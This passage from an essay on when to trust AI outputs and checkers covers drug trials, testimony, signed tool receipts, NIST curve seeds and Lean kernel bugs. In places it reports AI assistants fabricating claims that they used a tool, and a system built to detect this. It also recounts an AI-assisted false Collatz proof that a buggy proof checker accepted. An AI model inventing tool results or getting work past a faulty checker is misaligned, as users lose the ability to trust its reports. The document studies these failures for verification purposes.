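Richardson's team gave two reasons why baricitinib might help Covid-19 patients. It might calm the dangerous immune reaction in severe cases, and it might hinder the virus from entering cells by blocking an enzyme called AAK1. In 2020, a team led by Justin Stebbing, who had also signed the original proposal, tested the second idea in a laboratory. They found that the drug binds strongly to AAK1 and two related enzymes. They then treated small clusters of human liver cells with the drug and exposed them to the virus. At drug concentrations that patients can reach, the treated clusters became less infected than untreated ones.

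The untreated clusters of liver cells matter because they show what would have happened without baricitinib, but the experiment was done in a dish, not in patients. The team also reported that a few patients had recovered after taking the drug. Without similar patients who had not taken it, nobody could tell how many would have recovered anyway.

A large trial, COV-BARRIER, supplied that comparison in 2021. It randomly assigned 1,525 hospital patients to baricitinib or a placebo, on top of their usual treatment. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. The main outcome, needing more help with breathing or dying within 28 days, occurred in 27.8% of patients on the drug and 30.5% of those on the placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. The difference in deaths alone was larger, at 8% with the drug and 13% with the placebo.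 But a trial that records many outcomes may show a large difference in one of them by chance, so this result needed repeating.

The British RECOVERY trial repeated the comparison in 8,156 patients, with death within 28 days as the main outcome. Of the 4,148 patients assigned to baricitinib, 514 died, compared with 546 of the 4,008 who received only usual care. After adjustment for age, the death rate was 13% lower with baricitinib, a much smaller reduction than in COV-BARRIER, where the risk of death fell by more than a third. The second trial confirmed that the drug saves lives but suggested that the first had overestimated the benefit.

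A made-up example shows why one success is often not enough. Suppose that one in ten drugs proposed by AI systems works, and that 80% of the drugs that work pass a trial, as do 5% of those that don't. A drug that passes one trial is then only 64% likely to work, while one that passes two independent trials is 97% likely to. Testing more drugs also makes a false success more likely. If a laboratory tests ten useless drugs once each, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. As with other checkers, a second trial adds less if it shares a fault with the first, such as the same contaminated cells.

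Even a well-replicated trial supports only the claim it tested. RECOVERY showed that baricitinib reduces deaths, but not that blocking AAK1 contributes to this, since the drug's effect on the immune system could account for the whole benefit. The laboratory work supports the AAK1 explanation in liver cells, but the trials could not establish whether it also holds in patients.

### What remains to be trusted

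| Check | What acceptance most directly supports | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Software tests | The program gave the expected results on these inputs | The expected results, the software that ran the tests, and the program's behaviour on other inputs |
| Proof about a program | The program, as modelled, meets its specification | The specification, the unverified parts, the supporting software and the machine |
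| Comparison with sources | The sources, read in this way, support the claim | The sources, the search and the reading |
| Model judge | A model accepted the claim | The judge's error rates on claims like this one, and its independence from the model that wrote the answer |
| Experiment | The effect occurred under these conditions | The instruments, the analysis, honest reporting, and the similarity of new cases to those studied |

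In a test or an experiment, the thing being checked affects the result directly. A faulty program can crash during the test, and if baricitinib had been useless, the two groups in the RECOVERY trial would probably have had similar death rates. Sources and judges can also reflect the facts, but only through somebody's earlier observations. If those observations were wrong, even an accurate reading of the sources will repeat the mistake.

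Some claims are better checked against sources than by experiment. RECOVERY took almost eleven months to recruit its baricitinib patients, and a doctor who wants to know whether the drug works should read the results, not run another trial. Comparing the claim with sources is enough to justify the doctor's belief, because the sources report large randomised trials by separate teams. In February 2020, the same comparison would have led back to a computer's suggestion and the reasoning of the people who proposed it.

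## How the source and history of an output bear on belief

A doctor who learns from the RECOVERY results that baricitinib saves lives is relying on what other people report. Philosophers call such reports *testimony*, a term that covers anything people tell others in speech or writing, and most of what anyone knows about history, medicine or distant places comes from it. Someone who reads a thermometer also relies on an outside source, but the reading isn't considered testimony. A language model is a machine too, but it produces sentences, and philosophers disagree about whether its output is more like testimony or a thermometer reading.

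### Testimony or instrument

According to the *instrument view*, believing a model's answer is like believing a thermometer. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, starts from Ernest Sosa's account of such beliefs, which requires that the instrument be reliable in the situation and that the user have some reason to assume so, such as past success or other people's advice. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller object that every instrument is slightly inaccurate, so no instrument could meet the first condition. Iizuka answers that a person who sees 1:55:06 on a clock normally believes only that it is about 1:55. Iizuka also replaces reliability with *stability*, a constant relation between the display and the world. A clock that is always ten minutes fast is stable, and an owner who knows about the error can learn the time from it.

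Freiman also worries about applying this view to language models, because theories of instruments explain how a user turns a reading into a belief, but a model prints a complete sentence that already has a meaning.

The *testimony view* treats the model's answer more like a friend's. Most accounts of testimony, however, require a testifier to have beliefs, an intention to inform, or responsibility for what they say, and their defenders usually conclude that machines cannot testify. Billy Wheeler proposes that a testifier must instead be able to deceive or to withhold information when the situation calls for it, and he thinks some machines can.

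Iizuka suggests classifying the beliefs by what the reader does. A reader who takes an output at face value is treating the model as a testifier, while one who uses the output as a clue to something else is treating the model as an instrument. In Iizuka's example of the second, ChatGPT often translated the philosophical term "defeat" into Japanese with a word for losing a contest. A philosopher who knows this can substitute the right word, much as the clock's owner subtracts ten minutes.

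Readers who take outputs at face value can still be selective, and Iizuka models this with a reader who recognises true claims as true, and false ones as false, 90% of the time. If 60% of the model's claims are true, the ones this reader believes are true

0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 93%

of the time. This is the odds rule with the reader as the checker. Iizuka warns that nobody knows how good people are at this with language models, whose mistakes may not come with the signs that give human speakers away. People also tend to ask about things they don't know. If the reader can do no better than a coin toss, the figure falls back to 60%.

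Readers can use the classification to identify what they need to know about a model, either how often it is right or what pattern its errors follow. But they can't use it to determine when they are justified in taking an output at face value.

### Trust by default

Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether hearers need independent reasons to trust a human speaker. Thomas Reid thought that people are naturally inclined to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, and that a hearer may rely on this without first investigating the speaker. Tyler Burge similarly holds that people are entitled to accept what they are told, if they understand it, unless they have stronger reasons not to. David Hume held that testimony deserves trust only because experience has shown that reports usually match the facts. Elizabeth Fricker also thinks hearers need independent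 reasons, and expects them to watch for signs that a speaker is insincere or incompetent.

The main argument for default trust is that nobody could collect enough independent evidence. Checking a history book usually means reading other history books, and children have to accept most of what they hear before they can check anything. Fricker's side replies that adults are no longer in that position, and are gullible if they believe strangers without considering their honesty or competence.

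Reid's reason doesn't apply to machines, because a language model has no natural inclination to tell the truth. Training may give it a tendency to produce true sentences, but someone has to measure the strength of that tendency. Burge's reason applies better. He argues that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and that we can generally expect rational sources to present truths. Rational people did write most of a model's training text, but the model can recombine their words into a claim that none of them made, such as an invented birthday.

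In practice, the two sides give most users the same advice. Anyone who knows that models make things up in fluent prose has a defeater for default trust, and so needs a reason to trust a particular output. The sides differ about someone who has never heard of this problem. Under Burge's principle, that person's belief may be justified, while Hume and Fricker would ask what reason the person had for it.

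### Learning from a source that does not know

On the *transmission view* of testimony, a hearer can gain knowledge from a speaker only if the speaker has that knowledge. If a language model knows nothing, because it has no beliefs or was only guessing, then on this view nobody can learn anything from its word.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues against this view with the example of a creationist schoolteacher who considers it her duty to teach what the scientific evidence supports. She tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her. The pupils now seem to know this, although the teacher doesn't, because she doesn't believe it. Lackey concludes that the statement has to be reliable, but that it doesn't matter whether the speaker knows it.

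Iizuka retells a case from Peter Graham. Alan is a visitor from another planet where people speak English with all the colour words swapped. Without knowing it, he wears lenses that invert colours. The two reversals cancel out, so his statement "the sky is blue" is true, even though he believes the sky is the colour other people call yellow. His hearers can apparently still learn the sky's colour from him.

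Defenders of the transmission view can reply that, in the teacher's case, someone earlier in the chain still has the knowledge. Biologists know how humans evolved, and the teacher can pass on that knowledge without having it. This reply also covers a model that prints Einstein's birthday, but not one that prints a new result, such as a counterexample no person had thought of before. If people can come to know such a result, their knowledge didn't start with a person who already had it.

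A parallel debate concerns inference. *Counter-closure* principles hold that if someone knows a conclusion only because they inferred it from certain premises, they must know those premises too. Federico Luzzi, who named the principle, questions it, and the best-known counterexample comes from Ted Warfield. A speaker counts 53 people at his talk and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough, but he has counted one person twice and only 52 are there. He seems to know that he has enough handouts even though he doesn't know that there are 53 people.

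Defenders of counter-closure answer that his real premise was that there were *about* 53 people, which he did know. Whichever side is right, the size of the likely errors matters. Suppose a model adds up a firm's invoices and prints €48,310 when the total is €48,130, and the manager concludes that spending is below the €100,000 limit. If the model's errors are always small, the conclusion could not easily have been wrong, but if the model often drops a whole page of large invoices, the manager is right by luck. A source can therefore be accurate enough to support a conclusion people draw from its figure, even if it is too inaccurate for them to know the exact figure.

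A certificate avoids both debates. If a model prints Cole's two factors of 2^67 − 1, a reader can multiply them and base the belief that the number is composite on that multiplication, without assuming that the model is reliable or knew anything. Similarly, when a passer-by points at a rare bird in a tree, people who look up can see the bird for themselves, even if the passer-by was pointing at random.

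This applies only to the person who does the multiplication. A colleague who hears about the result is again relying on testimony, though from someone who has checked. A reader who sees only the word "verified" is relying on whoever added it.

### What a record of origins can do

Readers without a certificate can often use *provenance*, the record of where a claim or its evidence came from and what was done to it.

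Such a record can place a claim in a group with a known error rate. Suppose a website publishes summaries of court rulings written by a model. The model wrote half of them with access to the ruling, and 2% of these are wrong. It wrote the other half from memory, and 20% of these are wrong. A reader who can't tell them apart should expect any summary to have an 11% chance of being wrong. A truthful label changes that to 2% or 20%, even though the text of the summary stays the same.

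Learning an output's provenance can also create or remove an undercutting defeater. Someone who learns that a model took a dosage from a retracted paper should stop relying on the answer, even though the dosage may be correct. If they then learn that the journal retracted a different paper with a similar title, they can rely on the answer as before.

Finally, if a record includes the data, the program's version and any random numbers used, other people can rerun the analysis and check whether they get the same result. This lets them test the record on that point instead of trusting it.

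### Signed records

All of this requires an honest record, and a language model can invent one. An assistant may report that it searched someone's email when it never did. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS that guards against this. When the model asks for a tool, such as an email search, a separate program runs the tool and writes a receipt. The receipt contains

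- the name of the tool, the time and how long the call took,
- a *hash* of the request and another of the full result (a hash is a short code computed from data, and almost any change to the data changes it),
- the number of results and some facts extracted from them, such as the sender's name, and
- a signature computed with a secret key that the model cannot see.

The model then writes its answer and states which receipt supports each claim. If it cites a receipt that doesn't exist, or reports five emails where the receipt records three, the system detects the mismatch.

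Basu also sorts claims by their source, using categories from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy and later thinkers. "Alice sent three emails" comes directly from the tool, and the system compares it with the receipt. "Alice seems worried" is an inference, so the system can check only that the underlying emails exist. "Nothing was found" requires an empty result, and a claim about an outside source requires that the assistant fetched that source. The remaining categories are claims with no evidence and comparisons. A reader learns more from these labels than from a single mark of "verified".

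In tests on 1,800 made-up scenarios in four languages, the system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false reports that nothing was found. Basu inserted these errors deliberately, and errors that models make on their own may be harder to catch. Basu also says that changing the recorded number of results would invalidate the signature, but the formula given for the signature leaves that number out. Someone who still had the full result could confirm it by its hash and count again. Checking this kind of signature takes the same secret key as making it, so the receipts protect users from the model's fabrications but not from a dishonest operator.

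*Content credentials* apply a similar idea to photographs, videos and other files. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of how the file was made and edited, which may include whether a generative model produced it. Anyone can check the signature with a public key, but forging it would require the matching private key. A hash ties the record to the file, so people can detect later tampering. However, people can strip the record, and most files never had one, so a missing record is weak evidence of forgery.

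An authentic record can still carry a false claim. A camera can validly sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake picture, and a real photograph of a 2019 flood can appear above a caption about a flood this week. Similarly, if the assistant searches for "Alise" instead of "Alice" and finds nothing, the receipt will correctly record zero results, and "there are no emails from Alice" will pass the check for claims of absence even if Alice has sent some. The receipt contains only a hash of the request, so nobody could see the misspelling without the original request.

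More elaborate cryptography has the same limit. *Zero-knowledge proofs* can show that a particular model produced a particular output without anyone having to rerun the model, but Basu points out that a model can carry out its calculation correctly and still produce a falsehood. Such records support claims about an output's history. To be justified in believing the output itself, the reader also needs a reason to think that outputs with this history are usually true, or that their source is. Only that further reason was missing when EG-VAR logged its queries faithfully but verified a false height for Mont Blanc.

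### Is this the genetic fallacy?

Logic textbooks warn against the *genetic fallacy*, which is judging a claim by its origin instead of the evidence for it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream about a snake biting its own tail. Rejecting the structure for that reason would have been a mistake, because chemists had other evidence for it. By the same reasoning, it may seem unfair to doubt a claim because a machine produced it.

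The charge is right when better evidence is available. But when people have only a source's word for something, the source is part of the evidence, and ignoring it would mean treating an expert and a stranger alike. The odds rule can be used to calculate how much the source should matter. For example, one model's claims might be true 40% of the time and another's 1% of the time.

| Check that accepted the claim | Claim from the 40% model | Claim from the 1% model |
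|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 1% |
| Accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones | 85.7% | 8.3% |
| Accepts all true claims and one false claim in a million | over 99.99% | 99.99% |

A reader who relies on the middle check would make a serious error by ignoring where the output came from. The origin hardly matters under the strict check. For example, a reader who multiplies two factors proposed by a model and gets the right number doesn't need to ask how the model found them.

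A poor origin is usually only an undercutting defeater, and people commit the fallacy when they treat it as a refutation.

### Where the seeds came from

In October 2026, a machine's claim about provenance proved easy to check, although the only person known to have described the matter had misremembered it.

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects much of the traffic on the web. The curves in question have equations of the form

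y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p),

where "mod p" means keeping only remainders on division by a large prime p. The method is secure only if a certain calculation on the curve's points is easy in one direction and impractically slow in reverse. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, explains that nearly all values of b were thought to be safe, but that someone who knew of a rare weakness could in principle choose a bad one.

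To prevent this, the designers computed b from a hash of a published *seed*, an arbitrary 160-bit number. Nobody knows how to work backwards from a desired b to a seed. But a dishonest designer could try many seeds, keep one that gave a weak curve and publish only that. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) describes this as a game in which a central authority called Jerry has to produce a curve and supporting data, such as a seed, that the public will accept. The data don't show how many curves Jerry threw away.

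The US standards agency NIST published its curves in 2000, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. People were suspicious partly because the NSA had put a backdoor, or secret weakness, into a random number generator that became another NIST standard. In 2014 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein asked Jerry Solinas of the NSA about the seeds. Solinas replied that they were hashes of a humorous English message he could no longer remember. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes his guess that it was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Several people believed him and searched for the message.

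An internal version of Anthropic's model Claude tried a different hypothesis, that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator of the 1990s. One clue, described in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026), was that in some of the seeds the first bit of every 32-bit block was zero. The probability of this happening by chance was 1 in 5,810, but one common generator always produces this pattern.

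The generator repeatedly multiplies a 48-bit number by a fixed constant and adds to it. It started from the time on the computer's clock, in seconds since the beginning of 1970. The NSA's program took 20 bytes at a time from the generator as a candidate seed and discarded candidates that gave unsuitable curves. With the clock at 871,696,354 (01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997), candidate number 1,842 is the published seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves.

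The clock reading and the candidate number are a certificate. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda reports in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) that he wrote his own version of the program to verify the claim. He had offered a prize for the answer three years earlier, and he paid it.

A match like this could hardly be a coincidence. Two years contain about 2^26 seconds, and with 8,000 candidates for each second, a search covers about 2^39 numbers. The probability that one of them would equal a given 160-bit seed by chance is about 1 in 2^121. Even if the model had tried a million other generators first, it would be only about 1 in 2^101. The same method also yields all ten published seeds for curves of this kind. How the model arrived at the idea therefore makes no difference to whether it is right. Solinas's account had been reasonable to believe, since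 he was there and had no obvious reason to invent a joke, but a program that prints the seeds is much stronger evidence.

The NSA could have tried many clock readings, since the discovery does not prove that it used the first. It is also unexplained why the standards contain only ten of the 21 usable seeds that the method gives in the runs Valsorda lists. He therefore assumes that the NSA could choose any second in 1997 and 1998 and any of the first 16 usable candidates, which gives about a billion options, or "barely 30 bits of freedom". Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to exploit 70 bits of freedom, and Valsorda concludes that the new evidence completely rules it out.

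How much this reduces the suspicion depends on how common weak curves are:

| Share of curves that are weak | Weak curves expected among 2^70 | Weak curves expected among 2^30 |
|---|---|---|
| One in 2^60 | 1,024 | about a billionth of one |
| One in 2^20, or about a million | about 10^15 | 1,024 |
| All of them | all 2^70 | all 2^30 |

The history of the seeds is excellent evidence that nobody selected a curve with a very rare weakness. It is much weaker evidence against a weakness that affects as many as one curve in a million. For that case, one has to rely on a different argument, by Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, that other researchers would probably have found such a weakness after so many years. Cook's statement that Anthropic showed the curves "were not seeded with a backdoor" is therefore a little too strong.

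The bottom row of the table became important within seven weeks. In October 2026 Valsorda wrote that he would now recommend the NIST curves over their main rival. At the beginning of December the NSA urged an immediate move to newer encryption methods, citing discoveries by AI companies. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that P-256 and that rival are both "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He notes that the NSA tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, and so treats P-256 as a problem. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident because earlier NSA guidance had already specified P-384, so he would expect to see it in the advisory with or without a new attack.

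If Valsorda is right, the weakness affects curves of this size regardless of how their seeds were chosen. The innocent history of the P-256 seed removed a reason to distrust the curve, but it was not evidence that the curve was secure.

Outsiders can't check the December claim as they could the October one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that unreleased models at both companies found the weaknesses and that the companies will not publish their methods. Secrecy is sensible while so many systems remain exposed, but it leaves the public with only testimony. Tsai (2026) collects some of it in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, including a statement by Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, that he had been briefed but could not give details, and a report that British officials confirmed the discovery but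 saw "no immediate threat". These people have reputations to lose, and some of them have seen more than the public has, so the public is justified in believing that there is a real weakness. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had found the weakness separately, and it does not settle whether Valsorda or Hurst is right about P-256.

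## How a checker can be trusted before it is proved reliable

Valsorda confirmed the origin of the P-256 seed with a program he had written himself, but he still had to trust that program and his computer. He could have tested both, but then he would have had to trust the tests.

### The regress

If a check gives warrant only after somebody has checked the checker, that second check needs a third, and so on, so no check would ever give warrant. In *On Epistemic Entitlement* (Wright and Davies, 2004), the philosopher Crispin Wright illustrates the sceptic's reasoning with a tape measure. The sceptic argues that a measurement can't be stronger evidence that Wright's desk is 1.75 metres long than his independent grounds for thinking that the tape was accurate and that he read it properly.

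Philosophers have three classical responses to the regress of reasons. Foundationalists hold that the chain stops at beliefs that need no support from other beliefs. Coherentists allow the chain to form a circle, so that beliefs support one another as parts of a system. Infinitists allow it to go on for ever. Each response raises a problem for someone who relies on a proof checker. The belief that a large piece of software is reliable seems to need support from other beliefs, a set of beliefs can fit together and still be wrong, and nobody can run an endless series of tests.

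Many fallibilists reject the assumption that starts the regress. They hold that a checker can give warrant before anyone has established that it is reliable, as long as the user has no defeater. Cohen, in *Bootstrapping*, describes theories on which seeing a table justifies people in believing it is there, even without any prior reason to think their eyesight is reliable. Doubts about their eyesight matter only as possible defeaters. Goldman's reliabilism has the same structure.

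### A gauge that certifies itself

Jonathan Vogel published the best-known objection in 2000. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has never looked into whether it is reliable and has no evidence either way. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, spreads her reasoning over ten days. Each day she

1. sees that the gauge reads, say, "full",
2. believes that the tank is full, and
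3. infers that the gauge is right this time.

After ten days she concludes that the gauge has a perfect record and is therefore reliable.

Suppose a driver reads her fuel gauge, believes the tank is as full as the gauge shows, and infers that the gauge is right this time. After doing this ten times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. If a reliable gauge can give warrant without prior evidence that it is reliable, it is hard to say where she goes wrong. Her eyesight justifies her belief about the reading, and the gauge justifies her belief about the fuel. It follows logically from these two beliefs that the gauge is right, and people often generalise from ten successes. But she never looked in the tank, so she has learned nothing about whether the gauge works. Philosophers call this procedure *bootstrapping*.

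A checker can get a perfect record in the same way. In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, the checker gave the correct verdict on 900. Someone who scored it by its own verdicts, counting every accepted answer as right and every rejected one as wrong, would find all 1,000 verdicts correct, and would get the same result for a checker that gave verdicts at random.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that this problem extends beyond reliabilism to every theory on which a source can justify beliefs before anyone has reason to think the source reliable, as Titelbaum reports in *Tell Me You Love Me*. McBride (2017), in *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge*, retells one of Cohen's cases, which doesn't depend on a long track record. Cohen's son worries that a table in a shop is white and looks red only because red lights are shining on it. Cohen replies that the table looks red, so it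 is red, so it is not a white table under red lights. This reasoning is much too easy, because a white table under red lights would have looked the same.

### What is wrong with the procedure

Titelbaum argues that an investigation can support a conclusion only if it could also have counted against that conclusion. Roxanne knows before she starts that her method will never turn up evidence against the gauge. Titelbaum calls this a *no-lose investigation* and compares it to a king's attempt to find out whether his jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully if he has had any, and to invent convincing ones if he hasn't. Even if every story is true, the king can't learn the answer from them.

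Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, explains the mistake in terms of probability. Roxanne observes only a series of readings, so her confidence in the gauge should depend only on how likely those readings are if it works and if it doesn't. A checker that scores itself is certain to get a perfect score whether or not it is reliable, so by the odds rule the score leaves the odds unchanged. Beddor also argues that, under certain conditions, updating by Bayes' theorem on all one's evidence is the most reliable method available. If so, reliabilists can fault Roxanne by their own standard.

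People can still learn about an instrument from its own readings. If the gauge still reads "full" after a 300-mile drive, Roxanne has evidence that it is stuck. Likewise, a checker that accepts both a claim and its opposite must make mistakes. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, therefore argue for modest restrictions on this kind of reasoning rather than a complete ban.

This explains why Roxanne can't conclude that the gauge is reliable, but it doesn't settle whether she was justified in believing the tank was full. Barnett argues that she was not. If she were justified in believing both that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, she could hardly remain undecided about whether the gauge is right. He concludes that people need some justification for thinking a source reliable before they trust it about anything.

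In another of Barnett's examples, Raymond visits an island where knights answer every question correctly, knaves answer every question incorrectly and fools answer at random. He asks a man there whether he is a knight. A knight or a knave would say yes, and a fool would say yes half the time. If the three types are equally common, a "yes" raises the probability that the man is a knight only from 33% to 40%. Raymond would do better to ask ten questions whose answers he already knows. A knave would get them all wrong, and a fool would get them all right about one time in a thousand.

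Barnett's requirement may bring back the regress, because the prior justification has to come from somewhere. James Van Cleve argued in 2003 that any theory that rules out bootstrapping leads to scepticism. William Alston instead accepted circular justification. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he held that people can use the past success of their senses to justify believing that their senses are reliable, even though they know of that success only through their senses. Perhaps they have to, since they can't test perception without using it. That reason doesn't apply to Roxanne, who could check her fuel gauge with a dipstick.

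### Entitlement and independent evidence

Wright offers a different way to stop the regress. He calls a proposition a *cornerstone* for an area of thought if someone without warrant for it could not rationally claim warrant for any belief in that area. That there is a material world is a cornerstone for beliefs about tables and trees. Wright accepts the sceptic's argument that nobody can get evidence for such propositions, but suggests that people may have an *entitlement* to accept them, a warrant that requires no evidence at all. (Burge uses the word differently.)

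One objection is that accepting a proposition without evidence carries a risk, which seems to pass to every belief that depends on it. *Epistemic entitlement, epistemic risk and leaching* (2022) states this objection in terms of probability and offers two replies for Wright's side. *On Epistemic Alchemy* raises another objection, that people could too easily turn a mere entitlement into a justified belief. For example, they could accept without evidence that the lighting is normal, come to believe that a table is red, and deduce that it is not a white table under red lights.

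Even if these objections can be answered, Wright's idea gives little help with a particular checker. Someone who distrusted Lean's kernel could still rely on another kernel or read a proof themselves, so the kernel's reliability is not a cornerstone for mathematics. An entitlement may cover memory, the senses and simple logic, which people need for any check, but trust in a piece of software should rest on evidence about it.

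That evidence need not come from an already certified instrument. Suppose Roxanne has no strong reason to trust either her gauge or her dipstick, and thinks each has an independent 50% chance of working. Each shows one of four levels, and a faulty one shows a level at random. There is a 25% chance that both work, and if either is faulty, they have a one in four chance of agreeing on any given day. After three days of agreement, the probability that both work is about 95%, and after ten it is over 99.999%.

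The calculation assumes that faulty instruments err independently. If she had also allowed for a 1% chance of a shared fault that always gives both the same wrong reading, the probability could never rise above about 96%, however many times the instruments agreed.

People may trust a checker before anyone has proved it reliable if they have some modest initial reason to, such as knowing who built it and how, and if it has passed tests that it could have failed, like the one Lean's kernel recently failed. This seems the best answer to the regress for checkers.

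### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly apply one rule: halve the number if it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 if it is odd. For example, starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separately written kernel. According to de Moura, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it on 28 July to a short proof of False, which no sound checker should accept, and reported the problem. People could then see that the kernel was at fault without knowing anything about the conjecture. The developers proposed a fix an hour later. Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

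Two unrelated mistakes had let the disproof through. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. Nanoda did check that part but had a different bug, which Jeremy Chen had already reported. Its developers had fixed that bug about a week earlier, so only an outdated version of Nanoda accepted the disproof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

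People writing Lean in the usual way could not have triggered the bug by accident, because Lean catches the faulty definition before it reaches the kernel. Exploiting the bug requires a program that passes the definition directly to the kernel. Comparator, the tool for checking proofs from untrusted authors, did not protect its users, according to Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026.

The Collatz bug was one of many that year. Six days before that release, Lean (2026) fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with a specialised cybersecurity AI system and found several more mistakes. People using Claude also found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly called Coq.

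### Separately written checkers

The usual advice is to run an exported proof through a second kernel. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that this is worth the memory exported proofs use. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel had missed, and one such checker, nanoda, had recently failed to reject the Collatz disproof.

The bugs that came to light over the next three weeks offer a better test. De Moura and Lean's release notes of 21 August 2026 describe how nanoda dealt with them:

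| Mistake in Lean | What happened with nanoda |
|---|---|
| The Collatz bug | An outdated version accepted the bad proof because of a separate bug |
| The mistakes Selsam had found by 1 August | Nanoda caught them all |
| A wrong rule for recognising propositions | Nanoda accepted the bad proof too |
| A stored result that depended on the order of earlier comparisons | Nanoda caught both exploits |
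| A memory error in Lean's runtime | Nanoda was unaffected, because it does not use that runtime |

So a second kernel does catch many errors, though in these cases people had found the bug before trying it on nanoda. The third row is worrying because both kernels accepted the same bad proof, even though they have different authors and are written in different programming languages. De Moura notes that another kernel, lean4lean, shared the Collatz bug because its author had adapted the relevant part from the official kernel. A list of kernels that accepted a proof is therefore more informative to someone who knows which of them share code and whether they were up to date.

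Paulson would rather reduce what a kernel has to do. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for defining new data types, and he had heard that the Collatz bug came from one of them. In the proof assistants HOL Light and HOL4, developers derive such features outside the kernel from a few basic principles, so a mistake in them can't produce a false theorem. He admits this is very tedious. His argument for small kernels is good, but a mathematician whose proof depends on Mathlib can't easily move it to another system, so a second Lean kernel is the practical option for them.

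### A public collection of good and bad proofs

Raymond's best method was to ask questions whose answers he knew, and Lean's developers do something similar in the Kernel Arena, a public collection of tests for kernels. A kernel must accept the valid proofs in it and reject those that contain a deliberate error. After the Collatz bug, the developers added tests based on the exploit.

Lean's page for the checker kiota lists the results of a kernel that its author wrote from scratch. Of 97 proofs that it should have rejected, it rejected 95, and of 150 that it should have accepted, it accepted 147, including the whole of Mathlib. It gave no verdict on the other five. It made no errors, then, though one of the proofs it could not handle was a large one about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. (A further 30 tests allow either verdict.)

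These results are evidence because kiota could have failed, but they don't establish a very low false-accept rate. Even if the 95 bad proofs were a random sample of all bad proofs, rejecting every one would show only that the rate is probably below about 3%. The sample isn't random, since people wrote many of the proofs to test for mistakes they already knew about. Until July 2026, a kernel with the Collatz bug could have passed every test in such a collection. Developers may also have improved their kernels until they passed, which would make a perfect score less informative.

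### Checkers with their own correctness proofs

A proof about the kernel can cover mistakes that nobody has thought of. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean project aims to state Lean's rules formally and prove that a kernel follows them. At the time of the Collatz bug, the project's consistency proof did not yet cover the relevant kind of definition. De Moura says finishing that part would have exposed the bug. This is plausible, because nobody can prove that a program performs a check it omits. Candle, a version of HOL Light that Paulson mentions, already has a correctness proof, and so do two of the kernels that checked the Riemann hypothesis proof.

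Such a proof needs a checker too. If Lean's official kernel checks the proof about lean4lean, a bug in that kernel could let a faulty proof through. This circularity is less damaging than Roxanne's, since people can check the proof with other kernels and any of them could reject it. A deeper limit comes from Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931. It states that a consistent formal system, meaning one with no proof of False, cannot prove its own consistency if it contains enough arithmetic and a computer could check its proofs.

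Suppose somebody used Lean to prove that Lean's kernel never accepts a proof of False.

1. Given enough time and memory, a kernel that implements Lean's rules in full accepts every proof that the rules allow.
2. If it never accepts a proof of False, the rules allow no such proof, so Lean's logic is consistent.
3. Lean would therefore have proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, this is impossible if Lean's logic is consistent.

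If Lean's logic is inconsistent, Lean can prove anything, including its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system could produce such a proof, so the proof would be worse evidence of reliability than the islander's claim to be a knight.

Despite Gödel's theorem, people can prove that a kernel's code follows Lean's rules, because the code can follow them whether or not they are consistent. The Collatz bug was a mistake in the code, so such a proof would have ruled it out. Proving that the rules themselves are consistent takes a stronger system, such as set theory with extra assumptions. Hales cites a translation by Werner which shows that if this set theory is consistent, so is a logic like Lean's. But proving the set theory consistent would take an even stronger system, which would need its own consistency proof.

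Mathematicians rely on set theory without a proof that it is consistent, and they have some evidence for doing so. In 1901 Bertrand Russell showed that the existing informal theory of sets was inconsistent by asking whether the set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself. Either answer implies the other. Later that decade Ernst Zermelo proposed axioms that exclude such sets, and in more than a century of heavy use nobody has found a contradiction in the version mathematicians now use. Somebody could have found one, as Russell did in the earlier theory, so this was not a no-lose investigation.

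### What a repaired bug does to earlier beliefs

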